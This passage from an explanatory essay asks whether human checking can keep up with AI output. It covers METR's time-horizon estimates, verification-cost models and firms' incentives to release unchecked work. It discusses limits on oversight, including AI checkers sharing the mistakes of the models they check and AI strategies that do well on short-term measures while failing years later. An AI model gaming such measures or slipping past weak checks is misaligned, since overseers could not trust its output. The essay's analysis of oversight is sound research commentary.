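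The alternative is for machines to do a growing share of the checking. If people's total checking time stays the same, the share of items that need a person has to halve each time output doubles, from 80% to 40%, then 20%, then 10%. After ten doublings, people could check fewer than one item in a thousand. They would still check as many items as they do now, and machines would check all the additional ones.

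### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. They estimated it at about 50 minutes for the leading models of early 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

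The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase every year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

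The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

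Kinniment and colleagues' full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR needs tasks that the best models often fail, and such tasks now take people a long time. In January, METR (2026) had measured how long people take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Two months later, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the test. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

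Another difficulty is that much important work has no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in METR's latest update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR needs human evaluators to assess such work, so it faces a version of the evaluator shortage it is helping to measure.

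### Why task length cannot stand in for volume

The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't fit Gan's formula, because a time horizon is the length of task an AI system can do, while G is the number of pieces of work people want to use. If G did double every 3.6 months, a 30% cut in checking time would offset only about eight weeks of growth.

Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 one-hour jobs a year. When the system's horizon reaches ten hours, the company gives it 100 ten-hour jobs instead, so G falls by 90%. If a ten-hour job takes ten times as long to check, the reviewers have as much work as before. The company might instead order 10,000 ten-hour jobs, but that depends on prices and on what its customers want, which the horizon doesn't measure.

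In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. An AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix. METR also says that estimating how much AI speeds up research requires separate records of the time people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves. The recorded checking time would measure κ directly.

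A 50% success rate is also weak evidence of whether people can skip checking the work. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

Results on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on converting scores from a different index into time horizons. But a large gap is plausible, since ordinary work is often less clearly defined than a test task.

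Measured output has grown much more slowly than horizons. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests rose by 35.7% in the year after engineers adopted agents. At that rate they would take more than two years to double.

### Two costs that move at different speeds

Gan's formula takes the volume of output and the supply of human time as given. Catalini and colleagues try to explain why the two would drift apart. Their model gives each task two costs:

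cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. They can afford to verify the work if checking it costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to spend on checking. Tasks therefore fall into four kinds, depending on whether firms would automate them and whether they can afford to verify them.

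| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work, and its quality is hard to confirm |

More computing power keeps moving tasks from the bottom row to the top, but there is much less pressure moving them from right to left. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as part of the cost, even if reading the proposal takes only an hour, because whoever approved it remains responsible until the result is known.

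More experienced people check work faster, but their pay can rise more than their speed. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much. If that expert checks four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues use their model to predict that firms will keep paying experts to check work where mistakes are expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Where the harm is spread thinly or the law is weak, firms will release more work unchecked. They expect the remaining experts to mostly examine samples, and the best paid may gather in a few large firms that can afford to insure AI output. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts help automate their own jobs because every correction and review comment they write can become training data.

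Most of the remedies Catalini and colleagues propose would lower the cost to verify or raise the budget for it. Governments could raise the budget by making firms liable for the harm they cause or by requiring insurance. Better monitoring and tamper-evident records of how an AI system produced its work would reveal errors sooner. Simulated practice would rebuild experience, but only up to a point. The researchers argue that AI can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly, so simulation cannot prepare people for work beyond what is already known.

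They also propose a limit on how much AI work a firm may use:

maximum AI work = acceptable risk ÷ (degree of misalignment × unverified share)

Misalignment here means how far AI departs from what people intended. If the unverified share rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the firm has to halve its use of AI. Such a rule would stop output from growing faster than people can check it, but someone would have to measure the misalignment first.

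### If machines make checking cheaper

AI can lower the cost of checking work as well as the cost of producing it. Human checking is still a bottleneck in Catalini and colleagues' model, but partly by definition, because they reserve "verification" for what machines cannot yet measure and count automated checks, such as software tests, as execution. How much work will need human checking is an open question.

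They accept that some results, including many in mathematics, are easy to verify without understanding how AI produced them. One example is the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released months after their paper. They also consider using AI to check other AI, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. But they worry that the producer and the checker will make the same mistakes, so that firms believe they have verified far more than they have.

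The disagreement therefore depends on how independent the checker's mistakes are. Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors, whatever their cause, leaves five. If the checker misses half of the errors because it has the same weaknesses as the system, and catches 90% of the rest, about 28 remain. Lean's kernel is close to the first case, because it checks proofs by fixed rules and does not rely on the AI that wrote them. A second copy of the same AI model is probably closer to the second.

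AI may also be improving fastest in fields where machines can check most of the work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The same kind of check can later help users check the model's work. Progress may be slower in research planning, but people will have to do nearly all the checking there.

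### If firms produce less or move people into review

Firms can respond to a shortage of reviewers by shifting engineers' time from coding to review, as the firms in Chen and Stratton's study did. Gan reports that ICLR, the machine learning conference, has kept about four reviews per paper since 2021 despite rising submissions, but that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident.

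Shifting time from production to review and recruiting more reviewers both have limits. An engineer who used to spend 14 hours a week coding and 6 reviewing could at most review for all 20. That would multiply reviewing time by 3.3, enough to keep up for about 21 months if output doubled every year. A conference can recruit reviewers from among its authors, which works well when growth comes from new authors. If existing authors each write twice as many papers, they also have to review twice as many.

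A firm could instead produce only as much as it can check. In Gan's terms, G would then stop growing and the checked share would stop falling. Chen and Stratton project that slow review will limit how much software firms produce, but Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to release unchecked work because other people will bear much of the harm.

Whether a firm holds back depends largely on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose a piece of AI work is worth $100 to a firm but has a 2% chance of causing $10,000 of harm, an expected cost of $200. A $50 check catches 80% of the faults, and fixing them costs nothing. The table shows the firm's expected profit.

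| Decision | Firm pays for all the harm | Firm pays for a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Release without checking | −$100 | $60 |
| Check, then release | $10 | $42 |

The firm checks its work if it must pay for all the harm, but not if it pays for only a fifth. In the second case, faster reviewers would lead the firm to check only if they brought the cost of the check below $32. Greater liability could also lead it to check, even if reviewers got no faster.

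Catalini and colleagues add that firms underinvest in checking even when it is useful, because some of the benefits go to others. One firm's work on a new testing tool, for example, can make checking cheaper for its competitors. They therefore treat such tools as public goods that governments should help pay for.

### If most output does not need a check

A fall in the share of work that gets checked can also look worse than it is. An AI agent might write ten versions of a program and discard nine, and nobody needs to review those nine carefully. G should include only work that someone intends to use. Even within that work, an error in a draft email usually matters less than one in a payment system.

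In the company with 8,000 items after three years, people have time to check about 800. If only a tenth of the items could do serious harm, people could check all of those. But if output doubled again and a tenth of it could still do serious harm, they could check only half of those items. Setting priorities is therefore another one-off gain, unless the share of items that could do serious harm keeps shrinking as output grows.

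Checking only the serious items also requires people to know in advance which ones they are, as a bank can with changes to its most sensitive code. Catalini and colleagues are more worried about work such as corporate strategy, where AI can produce good results on short-term measures while the failure takes years to appear. A manager would have little basis for choosing which strategies to check, because the dangerous ones could look as good as the rest.
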